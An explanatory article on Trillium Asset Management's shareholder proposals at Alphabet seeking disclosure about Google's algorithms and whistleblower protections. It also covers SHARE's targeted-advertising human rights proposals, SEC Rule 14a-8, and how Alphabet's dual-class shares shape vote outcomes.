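# Trillium Asset Management's shareholder proposals on AI and algorithms at Alphabet

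## How shareholder proposals work at Alphabet, and who controls the vote

A shareholder proposal is a request to a company or its board that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting. In the United States these votes are usually advisory, so a board may decline to act even when a proposal passes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had ten shareholder proposals on its ballot in June 2026, four of them explicitly about artificial intelligence (AI), and all ten failed. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, so no proposal can pass if both vote against it.

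Trillium Asset Management is a Boston firm that manages money using social and environmental criteria. In 2022 and 2023 it asked Alphabet's shareholders to back proposals for fuller disclosure about Google's algorithms, and in 2024 to back one making a board committee explicitly responsible for AI. Trillium files proposals for its own funds and for clients, so the shareholder named on a proposal is often not the firm itself. In 2026, for example, the Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund was the lead filer (the shareholder who submits a proposal and deals with the company) of a proposal on Alphabet's climate goals. Jonas Kron, Trillium's chief advocacy officer, leads this work and speaks for it in public.

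### From filing to vote

Most shareholders never attend an annual meeting. They vote by proxy, sending instructions in advance on a card the company supplies, and a proposal missing from that card has almost no chance of passing. At Alphabet's 2023 meeting, a shareholder raised a proposal from the floor about the vesting of performance stock units. It was not on the card, and Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) lists 8,959 votes for it and 12.8 billion against.

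Since 1942 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, has required companies to print qualifying shareholder proposals in the proxy statement, the document they send out before the meeting. The current version of that requirement is Rule 14a-8. State company law makes the board responsible for managing a company, and the SEC came to regard proposals that order a board to act as generally improper, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). Filers therefore mostly write their proposals as requests.

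A shareholder needs only a small stake to file a proposal. Under the SEC's *Shareholder proposals* rule, a filer must have held at least $2,000 of the company's voting securities for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Alphabet's Class C shares do not count because they carry no vote, and shareholders may not pool their holdings to meet the threshold. Before amendments that took effect in 2021, the SEC required $2,000, or 1% of the securities, held for one year. A transitional clause let some existing holders keep filing with $2,000 for meetings before 2023. An investment manager who files for a client generally needs the client's signed authorization, naming the company, the meeting and the topic.

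A person may submit only one proposal per meeting, and the proposal and its supporting statement together may not exceed 500 words. The filer must also offer times to talk with the company between 10 and 30 days after submission. Proposals are due 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. The deadline for the 2027 meeting is 25 December 2026, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

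Alphabet can then try to keep the proposal off the ballot. The rule has thirteen substantive grounds for exclusion. For example, a company may omit a proposal that deals with its "ordinary business operations", that it has already substantially implemented, or that duplicates another proposal on the same ballot. The burden of proof is on the company, which must send its reasons to the SEC and the filer at least 80 days before it files the final proxy statement. Companies have usually asked at the same time for a no-action letter, in which SEC staff state that they will not recommend enforcement if the company omits the proposal. These letters are not binding, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they have strongly influenced which proposals reach a vote.

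If the proposal goes to a vote, the company prints it in the proxy statement and may add a statement of the board's reasons for opposing it. The company must send the filer a copy of that statement at least 30 days before it files the final proxy statement with the SEC, so the filer has time to object to anything materially false or misleading. In 2026 the board printed an "Opposing Statement" under each of the ten proposals and recommended voting against all of them.

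The 500-word limit on proposals leaves little room for evidence, but filers can make a longer case in an exempt solicitation, a public notice in which a shareholder argues for a vote without collecting other holders' proxies. According to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*, large shareholders who campaign this way must file the notice with the SEC. Institutional investors also take advice from proxy advisers, which recommend how to vote on each item. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

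The filer or a representative has to present the proposal at the meeting. If neither appears, without good cause, the filer can lose the right to file at that company for two calendar years. To pass, a proposal needs a majority of the voting power present and entitled to vote, and Alphabet counts an abstention as a vote against. Shares on a signed proxy card with no instructions are also voted against, because they follow the board's recommendation. Shares held through a broker don't affect the outcome if the owner gives the broker no instructions. Alphabet publishes the totals within four business days on a Form 8-K filed with the SEC.

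### Three classes of shares

Alphabet has three classes of stock. Class A trades publicly and carries one vote per share. Class B carries ten votes per share and does not trade publicly; insiders hold nearly all of it. Class C trades publicly and carries no vote. On 6 April 2026, the date that determined who could vote at that year's meeting, the classes stood as follows.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
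| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5,823,665,113 | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B | 835,779,041 | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C | 5,456,336,540 | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |

Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, a combined 52.7%. BlackRock, the largest outside holder in Alphabet's ownership table, had 2.5%.

Class B accounts for a larger portion of the votes cast than of the votes available, because some Class A holders do not vote and others leave their shares with brokers who may not vote without instructions. If every Class B share was voted in 2026, the class supplied about two thirds of all votes for and against a typical shareholder proposal.

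### Support and outside support

Support means votes for a proposal divided by the total votes for and against. This excludes abstentions, so the percentage is slightly higher than it would be under Alphabet's method, which includes them.

With so many votes in insiders' hands, a figure such as 10% or 30% is hard to interpret. Outside support is an estimate of support among everyone else. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the estimate depends on an assumption: that every Class B share was voted, and voted with the board. On a proposal that the board opposes, those votes all belong in the "against" column, and removing them gives

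outside support = for ÷ (for + against − Class B votes).

The 2026 proposal for one vote per share shows how much Class B shares can affect a result. It received 3,847 million votes for and 8,503 million against, or about 31% support (3,847 ÷ 12,350). *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis on the filings-data site sec-api.io, reproduces these totals in rounded form from Alphabet's Form 8-K of 11 June 2026. The 835.8 million Class B shares carried 8,358 million votes. Subtracting those from the total leaves 3,992 million votes, and the 3,847 million votes in favor equal about 96% of that number.

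The assumption that all Class B votes were cast against the proposal can overstate outside support, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* describes it as conservative. If some Class B holders didn't vote or voted for the proposal, more of the "against" votes came from Class A, and outside support was lower than the formula gives. Alphabet's directors and executive officers held 92.2% of Class B, which leaves about 654 million votes with other people. In the extreme case where all of those votes went to the proposal and the directors and officers opposed it, support among Class A voters would have been about 80%. That is still a large majority, but the estimate deserves more caution when the vote is closer. It also excludes holders of Class C shares, which have no vote and make up nearly half of Alphabet's shares.

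### The proposal for one vote per share

NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan was the lead filer of that proposal, and Mercy Investment Services formally joined it as co-filer. They asked the board to take all practicable steps towards one vote per share and suggested a seven-year phase-out. They complained that Alphabet takes the public's money without giving the public an equal voice. As an example, they cited the creation of Class C stock, which they said passed mainly because of the insiders' ten-vote shares, despite other shareholders' opposition. They also pointed out that Google pays employees partly in Class C stock, which makes them part-owners without a vote.

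The board replied that the structure has given Alphabet stability, shields it from short-term pressure and lets management take large risks for long-term returns, with AI as the leading example. It added that an independent chair and independent committees hold management to account. Alphabet's commercial record gives the first argument some support. The second seems weaker to the extent that the same insiders' votes decide who sits on the board. The Class A holders who voted in 2026 had shared in the company's success, yet on the estimate above, nearly all of them wanted to end the structure.

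Support for equal voting has hardly changed in recent years. It was 30.8% in 2023, based on Alphabet's totals, and 30.7% in 2025, based on totals reproduced by Equibles, another filings site. Support can't rise much further without Class B votes. At the 2026 turnout, a proposal that won every vote except those from Class B shares would have received about 32%.

### The resubmission thresholds

That ceiling matters because a proposal needs enough support to return to the ballot. Under the SEC rule, a company may omit a proposal on substantially the same subject as one included in its proxy materials in the preceding five calendar years, if the latest vote was within the preceding three calendar years and fell short of a threshold. The threshold is 5% of votes cast if the subject has been voted on once, 15% if twice and 25% if three or more times. The SEC's increase from 3%, 6% and 10% took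 effect in January 2021.

These thresholds are much harder to meet at Alphabet than at a company with one class of stock. Based on the vote totals for the 2026 equal-voting proposal, a proposal that all Class B shares oppose needs about 15% of the outside vote to reach 5% support, about 46% to reach 15%, and about 77% to reach 25%. Under the old 10% threshold, a proposal on its third vote needed only about 31% of the outside vote.

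The equal voting proposal meets the highest threshold for resubmission. Two other proposals that returned in 2026 fell short of the 15% they needed. Trillium's climate proposal won about 7%, after about 8% the year before, and a proposal on the data that Alphabet uses for AI, from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, won about 12% both times. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* lists both as eligible to return in 2027, but it applies the 15% threshold after a third year. The rule's text applies it after the second vote. Alphabet could therefore exclude both, even though the AI data proposal won roughly 38% of the outside vote.

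### Changes at the SEC and the proxy advisers in 2025 and 2026

The procedure may not last much longer. In October 2025 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, called for a "fundamental reassessment" of Rule 14a-8. He also expressed "high confidence" that SEC staff would let Delaware corporations, which include Alphabet, exclude advisory proposals as improper under state law if a lawyer's opinion supported the claim.

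The following month, SEC staff stopped answering no-action requests for the season from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 (Ho, 2026, *SEC's Atkins says no-action policy shift yields few proxy season disruptions*). The consultancy Patomak's *A New Chapter for Shareholder Proposals* describes one exception, for claims that a proposal is improper under state law. Otherwise a company could exclude a proposal on its own analysis, with 80 days' notice to the SEC staff and the filer. A filer who disagreed could go to court. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality and Shareholder Proposal Reform* counts six lawsuits over the season and notes that proxy advisers rarely recommended votes against companies for excluding proposals.

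The proxy advisers were also under political pressure, with Congress considering legislation on their industry. Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would drop its single house voting policy in 2027 and move clients to policies they choose themselves. If it does, it will no longer have one recommendation on each proposal.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. A federal appeals court upheld that authority in 1947. A companion proposal would abolish notices of exempt solicitation, including voluntary ones. Under the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), state law and each company's own documents would determine the role of shareholder proposals. No state currently requires boards to publish shareholder proposals, according to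 the Pulitzer Center. Alphabet's bylaws would still let shareholders raise matters from the floor, but a matter raised that way in 2023 received only 8,959 votes, which suggests that this option has little effect. Management would also gain wider discretion to vote shareholders' proxies on such matters, unless each shareholder ticked a box to prevent it.

The SEC estimates that rescinding the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year. McRitchie (2026), who is campaigning against the change, objects in *Lobby Day* that the SEC assigned no dollar value to any of the rule's benefits. He reports that comments closed on 20 November and that a final vote could come before the 2027 season. Experts told Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, that lawsuits could pause the rescission. Anyone who wants a proposal in Alphabet's next proxy statement has to file it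 by 25 December 2026, without knowing which rules will apply.

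## 2021 to 2023: whistleblowers and disclosure about algorithms

Trillium's proposals on Google's algorithms followed a dispute about how the company treats employees who raise concerns. In December 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team and was researching the risks of AI, including Google's own. Gebru said the company fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a study arguing that AI that mimics language could hurt marginalized groups. Google maintained that she had resigned. On 19 February 2021 it also fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the study who had openly criticized Gebru's dismissal. *Alphabet Shareholder Requests Stronger Whistleblower Protections for Google Employees* (Schweller, 2021) describes Trillium's 2021 proposal as partly a response to the two firings.

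### The 2021 whistleblower proposal

For the 2020 annual meeting, Trillium worked with Open MIC, a nonprofit that organizes shareholder campaigns at technology companies, on a proposal for Alphabet's board to evaluate Google's whistleblower protections. The board replied that its policies were adequate. In April 2021, The Verge's *Alphabet shareholder pushes Google for better whistleblower protections* reported that Trillium had filed again. Hasnain's blog post under the same headline quotes Jonas Kron's explanation from that report that "the proof is in the pudding." Kron meant that Gebru's dismissal and continuing employee protests had undermined the assurance the board gave a year earlier.

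Trillium Asset Management's *Alphabet* (2021) urged the company's board to oversee a third-party review of how effectively its whistleblower policies protected human rights. The company would then publish a report that left out confidential information. Trillium cited a December 2020 complaint in which the US National Labor Relations Board alleged that Google had illegally fired and surveilled employees involved in organizing. It also cited an open letter about Gebru signed by thousands of employees.

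Trillium's case for an outside review depended on the difference between having a policy and enforcing it. It quoted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's warning that a ban on retaliation is unlikely to encourage reporting without a system to ensure the ban is respected. Trillium also cited a 2019 George Washington University study that associated a higher volume of whistleblowing reports with fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This finding is a reason to want employees to use internal channels, but weaker evidence that a published review would get them to do so.

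The board opposed the new version too, and it won 10.38% support. *Report on Whistleblower Policies and Practices Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in the database of PRI, an international investor network, lists three institutions that had said in advance that they would vote for it. One was the Universities Superannuation Scheme, a large British pension fund. If Class B shares made up about the same portion of the vote as in 2023, the proposal won roughly a third of outside votes. Because it was the second proposal on the subject in two years and fell short of the 15% that the SEC's rule requires after a second vote, Alphabet could have kept a third attempt off the 2022 ballot.

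### The evidence in the 2022 proposal

For Alphabet's 2022 annual meeting, Trillium asked the company to publish more about Google's technology. Its earlier request had been about whether employees could safely report problems with that technology. The Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund filed the new proposal with several co-filers, and it appeared as number 15 in Alphabet's *Notice of 2022 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2022).

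Most of the text gives reasons for the request, beginning with legislation. Trillium cited two bills in Congress. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act would have required companies to offer a version of their products that used an "input-transparent" algorithm, broadly one that ranks content without personal data unless the user provided it for that purpose. The Social Media Disclosure and Transparency of Advertisements Act would have required disclosure about targeted ads. In Washington, D.C., the attorney general had introduced a bill requiring companies to audit their algorithms for discriminatory impact. At least 17 states had considered general AI bills or resolutions in 2021, and four had enacted them. Trillium also cited the European Union's Digital Services Act, then a proposal, which would require platforms to give researchers access to ad archives and accept audits of their recommendation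 systems.

The other evidence concerned Google's conduct. Black video creators had sued YouTube and Alphabet in 2020, alleging racial discrimination. In 2021 The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, found that Google Ads blocked advertisers from using 83.9% of social and racial justice terms to choose where on YouTube to place ads. Trillium cited a New Zealand royal commission's finding that YouTube content had radicalized the man who killed 51 people at mosques in Christchurch in 2019. Trillium also mentioned Gebru's dismissal again, writing that Google had fired her after she found that its technology could perpetuate racism and sexism.

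Of these examples, The Markup's study best supports a request for disclosure, because journalists had to discover a significant restriction by testing terms themselves. Christchurch supports it less directly. Trillium's summary refers to content that the killer saw but leaves open how far YouTube's recommendations led him to it, though better disclosure might answer that kind of question. The bills mattered mainly as a business risk. *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL) 2022 Shareholder Proposals* (2022), a slide deck for investors from Investor Alliance for Human Rights, begins its case for the proposal by arguing that it would let them evaluate how Alphabet manages regulatory risk. In the same organization's *2022 Alphabet Shareholder Proposals* (2022), Kron makes a more urgent appeal: "Let's get this right, before it is too late."

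### What Trillium asked for

Trillium asked Alphabet to publish "more quantitative and qualitative information" about its algorithms and gave examples of what that information could include.

Trillium suggested that Alphabet disclose how it uses algorithms to target and deliver ads. Targeting means choosing an audience for an ad, and delivery is how the platform selects which people in that audience see it. A delivery algorithm that predicts who will respond can show an ad mostly to one sex or race even if the advertiser never asked for that. Trillium also suggested publishing error rates, meaning how often a system makes a wrong decision, such as removing a video that broke no rule or leaving up one that did. Its vaguest suggestion was to disclose the impact of algorithms on "user speech and experiences", which could cover anything from deleted comments to the videos that YouTube recommends.

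Trillium pointed to outside standards that Alphabet could adopt. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, had described what an effective ad archive should contain, meaning a database that researchers can search with software to see which ads ran and how advertisers targeted them. Researchers at New York University had proposed a standard for disclosing digital ads across platforms.

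The proposal was advisory, and even its terms made none of this compulsory. "Exact disclosures are within management's discretion," Trillium wrote, and management could also decide whether to consider the Mozilla and New York University standards. Trillium set no deadline and did not ask for an outside reviewer, although its 2021 proposal had asked for one. Another proposal on the same ballot, about data centers in countries with poor human rights records, requested a specific report within six months of the meeting.

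A flexible request is harder for the company to challenge as a matter of ordinary business than a detailed list of data to publish, and it is easier for cautious investors to support. However, if Alphabet had published a few more statistics and said that it had complied, Trillium would have had little basis in the text for disputing that.

### The 2023 text

Trillium filed again for 2023, this time on behalf of the John Hancock ESG Large Cap Core Fund. It repeated its request word for word and changed only the supporting evidence, as Trillium Asset Management's *Alphabet Inc* (2023) shows.

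Trillium added a reference to the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for independent evaluators to check algorithms for discrimination. Trillium also replaced the passage on the Digital Services Act with a reference to the AI regulation that the European Commission was developing, and removed the mention of the creators' lawsuit. In a new closing sentence, it argued that better disclosure would help Alphabet keep the trust of users and investors and so create long-term value, a point the 2022 text had left out.

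The proposal still cited both bills in Congress, but that part of its case was weaker than a year earlier because neither bill had become law when that Congress ended in January 2023. Their sponsors would have had to reintroduce them.

Kron presented the proposal at the annual meeting on 2 June 2023. According to IR Impact's *Investors call on Google bosses to be more transparent on AI*, he told the board that its existing disclosures failed to meet stakeholders' needs and named a list of former employees who had warned about the risks of AI. He said "this steady stream of voices" should concern investors. The speech returned to the concern behind the 2021 proposal. Shareholders who rely on employees leaving and speaking publicly get information haphazardly, and only when people are willing to risk their careers.

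### Alphabet's opposition statements

In its 2022 opposition statement, the board made three main arguments. It said that Alphabet already published a great deal about its products, and that studies had found its algorithms gave high-quality results without improper bias. It also argued that further detail could expose trade secrets and help people manipulate its services, for example by pushing poor pages up the search results.

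The board kept all of these claims in Alphabet's *Notice of 2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2023) and expanded the first considerably. It also argued that transparency about algorithms can be effective and safe when it focuses on what an algorithm is meant to do and "how it works in general terms". This was a clearer disagreement with Trillium than anything in the 2022 statement, because Trillium wanted data on what the systems did in practice.

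Most of the disclosures that the board cited fit that description. On advertising, it pointed to rules on what Google permits advertisers and publishers to do, and to annual Ads Safety Reports. Elsewhere in the 2022 proxy statement, Alphabet noted that the safety report published in 2021 counted about 3.1 billion ads blocked or removed. The reports' figures describe enforcement against bad ads, but don't show which groups of people see legitimate ads for jobs or housing. By 2023 the board could also cite My Ad Center and About this Ad, which let users block an ad or learn who paid for it. Those tools help individual users, but investors cannot use them to see patterns across millions of people.

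Alphabet came closest to meeting the request on error rates, at least for YouTube. Its quarterly enforcement report included data on appeals, which give a rough idea of how often creators contest removals. The report also included the Violative View Rate, an estimate of the percentage of views that go to videos that break YouTube's rules, which measures what the enforcement system misses. The board cited this metric in response to a different 2023 proposal on online safety law, but it would have been one of the board's better replies to Trillium. Alphabet offered no comparable figure for errors in Search or ad delivery.

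To address effects on users' speech and experience, the board relied on websites explaining how Search and YouTube work. In 2023 it also cited the YouTube Researcher Program, which had launched in July 2022 and gave researchers wider access to YouTube data. The program was a meaningful step because outsiders could use the data to study effects that Alphabet had not reported. But it covered only YouTube, and it offered access to data rather than the findings Trillium had asked for.

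The claim about favorable studies is hard to assess because the board did not name any in its answers to Trillium. In reply to another 2023 proposal, which alleged political censorship, it quoted Stanford researchers who found that search results did not exclude sources from either end of the political spectrum. That finding is relevant to political bias, but Trillium was mainly concerned about discrimination, and a balanced set of news sources doesn't show whether an ad system treats racial groups equally.

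The warning about manipulation is more convincing. If Google published the exact signals it uses to rank pages, spammers would exploit them. Unlike many other proposals on the ballot, Trillium's also lacked a clause allowing the company to omit proprietary information. Still, management would have chosen what to disclose and could have left out anything sensitive. An error rate or a breakdown of who saw an ad reveals much less about how a system works than its ranking signals would.

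In 2023 the board also argued that regulation was already producing more transparency. It cited the Digital Services Act and said Alphabet was building algorithmic transparency work into products including Search and Ads. This answered part of Trillium's request, particularly on ad archives. But European law gives Americans no right to equivalent disclosure about the services they use, and nearly all of the harms and most of the pending bills that Trillium listed in 2022 were American.

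### How shareholders voted

Trillium Asset Management's *Alphabet, Inc* (2022) reports that the 2022 proposal won 19% support overall and 56% among outside shareholders. Trillium does not explain how it reached the second figure, but share counts allow a rough check. Before a 20-for-1 stock split later that year, Alphabet had 44.4 million Class B shares, with 444 million votes, and 300.8 million Class A shares, with one vote each. If all Class B votes went against the proposal, the two figures are consistent only if Class A holders cast about three quarters of their votes. In 2026 they cast about 69%, and at that rate outside support in 2022 would have been closer to 60%.

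The difference may come from whose votes were removed. Supporters of the 2022 data center proposal calculated that it had 57.6% support from independent investors, in an analysis reproduced on the filings site CapEdge. They excluded the ten-vote shares of directors, officers and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, but kept those of other Class B holders. Removing fewer opposing votes produces a lower percentage.

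In 2023 support slipped to 17.02%, with 2,177,846,989 votes for the proposal and 10,618,493,044 against. Outside support can be estimated from the vote on equal voting rights at the same meeting, which drew 8,867 million votes against. If all the Class B shares opposed equal voting, they cast at most that many votes. Subtracting that number from the total on Trillium's proposal leaves 3,929 million votes, of which the votes in favor make up about 55%. Some Class A holders presumably opposed equal voting as well. If they did at the rate estimated for 2026, Class B cast about 8.7 billion votes and outside support for Trillium's proposal was about 53%.

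So the proposal probably won a majority of outside votes in both years, but only narrowly in 2023. If Class B holders cast even 5% fewer votes against it that year than the maximum, outside support was 50% or less.

Support for Trillium's proposal held up better than support for some others. The data center proposal returned in 2023 and won 13.1%, and its outside support, estimated in the same way, fell to around 42%. A proposal to align YouTube's policies with the strictest online safety laws won 18.0%, about the same as a separate one on targeted advertising. The National Legal and Policy Center's proposal alleging political censorship won 0.6%. It also asked for a report on how Google's platforms treat content, so investors were not backing every request for openness in this area.

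Why they backed this one is less clear. PRI's *Improving Algorithmic Systems Disclosures at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* names five asset managers that declared their support before the 2023 vote. Only one, Anima of Italy, gave a reason. It said that Alphabet had faced scrutiny over bias in its algorithms and that more reporting would help shareholders judge how the company managed the risk. Five early supporters are too few to represent the outside vote. The recommendations of ISS and Glass Lewis would be more informative, but neither Trillium's records of the two proposals nor PRI's entry for 2023 includes them. Without them, it is unclear how much of the support reflected investors' own analysis and how much followed a proxy adviser.

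In 2023, the proposal cleared the 15% resubmission threshold by about 258 million votes, so the rule did not force Trillium to change its request for 2024. A third vote would have been much riskier, because the threshold then rises to 25%. On the 2023 totals, reaching 25% would have taken about four fifths of the outside vote.

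## 2023 to 2025: a human rights assessment of targeted advertising

A proposal about how Google targets ads appeared just before Trillium's algorithm proposal on Alphabet's 2023 ballot. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian group that represents institutional investors, filed it for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, and filed again in 2024 and 2025. PRI's *Human Rights Assessment of Targeted Ad Policies and Practices* lists Trillium among seven investors that declared in advance that they would vote for the 2023 proposal. Trillium apparently never co-filed, as it is not among the proponents that SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025) lists for each year from 2022 to 2025.

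Trillium asked Alphabet to publish more information, including how its algorithms target ads, and let management choose what to release. SHARE instead asked for a human rights impact assessment, a study of how a company's activity affects, or could affect, people's rights. Alphabet would publish the assessment by a fixed date. It would hire an independent third party to carry out the work, so management would no longer be the only judge of what mattered.

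### The 2022 proposal on Federated Learning of Cohorts

SHARE's campaign began with a single product, Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), which Google announced in 2021 as a replacement for third-party cookies. Advertisers had long used these small files to follow people across the web, because they let companies other than the site a person is visiting recognize that person's browser. FLoC would sort people with similar browsing habits into large groups for advertisers to target. That would reduce the need to track individuals, but membership of a group could still reveal something about a person if, for example, many members had been reading about the same illness.

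For the 2022 meeting, SHARE filed a proposal on behalf of the church's pension plan, joined by CommonSpirit Health, a Catholic hospital operator. They asked for an independent human rights assessment of FLoC. In January 2022, after criticism from privacy advocates, Google replaced FLoC with Topics, a system that tells advertisers about a person's broad interests. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights still included the proposal in its slide deck after the switch, arguing that Topics needed an assessment too. SHARE then withdrew the proposal before a vote. The proponents had met Alphabet three times about it, but as far as they knew, Alphabet never commissioned the assessment.

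A request about one technology had lost its subject within months. In 2023 SHARE therefore asked about targeted advertising throughout Google's business.

### How targeted ads can harm people's rights

SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2023) explains how an ad reaches a particular person. Cookies and other trackers record what people do online. Companies add data they buy or obtain through sharing agreements, and algorithms use all of it to infer each person's interests. When someone opens a page with space for an ad, an automated auction begins. Advertisers bid according to whom they want to reach, and the winner's ad appears within milliseconds.

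This process can expose personal data even when the ad is harmless. Several bidders may receive information about a person even though only one wins the ad space. An algorithm may also infer something the person never chose to disclose, such as an illness or money trouble.

An advertiser can discriminate by excluding a group openly, or indirectly through a characteristic such as zip code. The platform's own algorithms can also discriminate, because they learn from data that reflects existing prejudice. SHARE's best example was Harvard research which found that searches for names associated with Black people were more likely to bring up ads for a service that provides arrest records.

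SHARE described this research as recent, but Latanya Sweeney published it in 2013, a decade before the vote. It shows that ads on Google have followed racial stereotypes, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens now. SHARE also cited a newer New York University study of male-dominated results for gender-neutral searches, but that study did not examine ads. The evidence was better at showing that harm was possible than at measuring it, which makes it a fair reason to ask for a study but a weaker basis for SHARE's claim that targeted advertising "often" results in discrimination.

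### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Proposal 13 in Alphabet (2024) asked for an assessment of Google's "artificial intelligence-driven" targeted advertising by 1 June 2025. The quoted phrase was new and narrowed the request on paper, but probably not much in practice, since the board called AI "fundamental to many of the Google Ads products" in its reply. All three versions of the proposal let Alphabet leave out confidential information and anything relevant to litigation.

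In 2023 and 2024, SHARE's proposal had shareholders "direct" the board to publish the assessment. In 2025, SHARE also changed "direct" to "request", which made it harder for Alphabet to exclude the proposal as an improper order to the board.

The supporting arguments changed more. In 2023 SHARE warned that legislators in Europe and the United States were close to severely restricting or even banning targeted ads. A year later it cited the European Union's forthcoming AI Act, which it said would require rights assessments for high-risk systems, including some connected with targeted ads. By 2025 it said only that the Act would regulate AI, and it relied more on Alphabet's conduct. It noted that the company had announced over 30 new ad features and products in one quarter without explaining what human rights checks it had made. SHARE also complained that Google's Ads Safety Report did not show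 which platforms bad ads came from or whether they had caused harm such as discrimination.

Every year, SHARE argued that an advertising system affecting billions of people deserved at least as much scrutiny as Google's celebrity recognition tool, which identifies famous people in images. In 2019 Google published a summary of the consultancy BSR's assessment of that tool.

The example shows that Google can open a product to outside review and publish findings, although it published only a summary. A facial recognition tool for celebrities is also a much smaller subject than an advertising business with revenue of $264 billion in 2024. Google was less open about an assessment of a planned cloud region in Saudi Arabia. The filers of the 2023 data center proposal complained that Google had published neither the findings nor the steps it took in response.

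SHARE also pointed to human rights assessments by Twitch, Microsoft and Meta, on subjects such as Twitch's platform policies and Microsoft's technology for law enforcement. These examples make such assessments look normal for large technology companies, but SHARE cited no company that had published one on its whole ad-targeting system.

### Alphabet's reply

The board opposed the proposal each year, arguing mainly that Alphabet already had people and rules to deal with these risks. Its Human Rights Program advises product teams on possible harms, carries out checks and consults outside experts. In 2023 and 2024 the board added that the Audit Committee's charter "specifically codified" responsibility for human rights. Alphabet has since removed that responsibility from the charter.

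In its reply, Alphabet (2023) also relied heavily on Privacy Sandbox, the project that included Topics. It said that Topics would leave out sensitive subjects such as health, race and sexuality. This answered part of SHARE's privacy concern, but much of the benefit depended on Google removing third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. Google later abandoned its plan to do so, as the National Legal and Policy Center pointed out in its own proposal in Alphabet's 2025 proxy statement.

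Much of the 2024 reply concerned generative AI. Alphabet said that it watermarked AI-generated images in ads and required election advertisers to disclose synthetic content. These measures govern how advertisers make ads, while SHARE was asking who sees the ads and what happens as a result.

The limits on housing, job and credit ads were more relevant. In the United States and Canada, Google bars advertisers from targeting or excluding people in these ads by gender, age, parental status, marital status or zip code. It developed the rules with the US housing department and extended them to consumer finance in 2024. Google also prohibits personalization based on sensitive categories, including race, religion and disability.

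These are real protections, and SHARE gave them little credit in its proposals. However, they restrict which audience an advertiser can choose, but not how Google's delivery algorithm selects people within it. The rules on gender, age and zip code also don't apply in most of the world.

The proponents mainly answered that a policy does not show what happens in practice. SHARE cited a February 2025 WIRED investigation into Display & Video 360, a Google platform for buying ads. WIRED found that, despite Google's rules, companies could target devices in the United States using lists of people believed to have chronic illnesses or financial problems. In August 2024 the Financial Times had reported that Google targeted ads at YouTube users aged 13 to 17, against its own policy. Google opened an internal investigation, and the campaign ended.

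Both cases, which journalists brought to light, show that Google's rules alone are poor evidence of results, though two cases can't show how often the rules fail. The board named no study of its own that measured the effects of ad targeting on different groups. It also didn't argue, as it had against Trillium, that the request could expose trade secrets. In reply to the 2023 data center proposal, the board listed human rights impact assessments as part of Google's normal process, which made it harder to explain why the company's largest business should not have one.

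SHARE left the assessment's method open, so the assessment would not necessarily show whether ads reach racial groups unequally. An assessor would need data on who saw the ads to find that out. One who only interviewed staff and read policies might produce another account of Alphabet's procedures. Trillium's request for information on ad targeting and SHARE's request for an independent study would have worked better together than either alone.

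### How shareholders voted

The proposal failed three times. The totals below come from Alphabet's 2023 results, Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) and Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025).

| Year | Votes for (millions) | Votes against (millions) | Support | Outside support (estimate) | SHARE's figure for Class A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 2,281 | 10,381 | 18.02% | 58–60% | 47.3% |
| 2024 | 2,342 | 10,276 | 18.56% | 57–59% | 48.1% |
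| 2025 | 1,784 | 10,696 | 14.29% | 45–47% | not given |

The ranges for outside support are calculated from each meeting's vote on equal voting, as was done for Trillium's 2023 proposal. For 2025, Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) also gives a direct count of 855.8 million Class B shares, which puts outside support at about 45%.

SHARE reports much lower percentages and does not explain them. They are consistent with removing about 7.8 billion opposing votes, roughly a billion fewer than the Class B total. SHARE may have counted some Class B holders as outsiders, as supporters of the 2022 data center proposal did. Whether the proposal won a majority of outside votes in 2023 and 2024 depends on which holders are counted as outsiders. Removing 7.8 billion votes in 2025 would leave support at about 38%. By either calculation, support was steady for two years and then fell sharply.

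In 2023 the proposal won slightly more support from outside shareholders than Trillium's did. According to SHARE, the two largest proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, recommended voting for it that year. SHARE also named public supporters, including the California pension funds CalPERS and CalSTRS, New York City's pension funds and Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Juana Lee of SHARE writes in Proxy Preview's *Alphabet's AI-Driven Target Ads Pose Human Rights Risks* (2025) that both advisers backed the proposal again in 2024.

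This support did not persuade Alphabet to negotiate. SHARE reports that the company refused to meet the proponents about the proposal in 2023 and 2024. In December 2024, more than 30 institutional investors managing over $1.5 trillion joined the proponents in a letter asking for the assessment. Alphabet replied that it was "unable to accommodate" their request for engagement.

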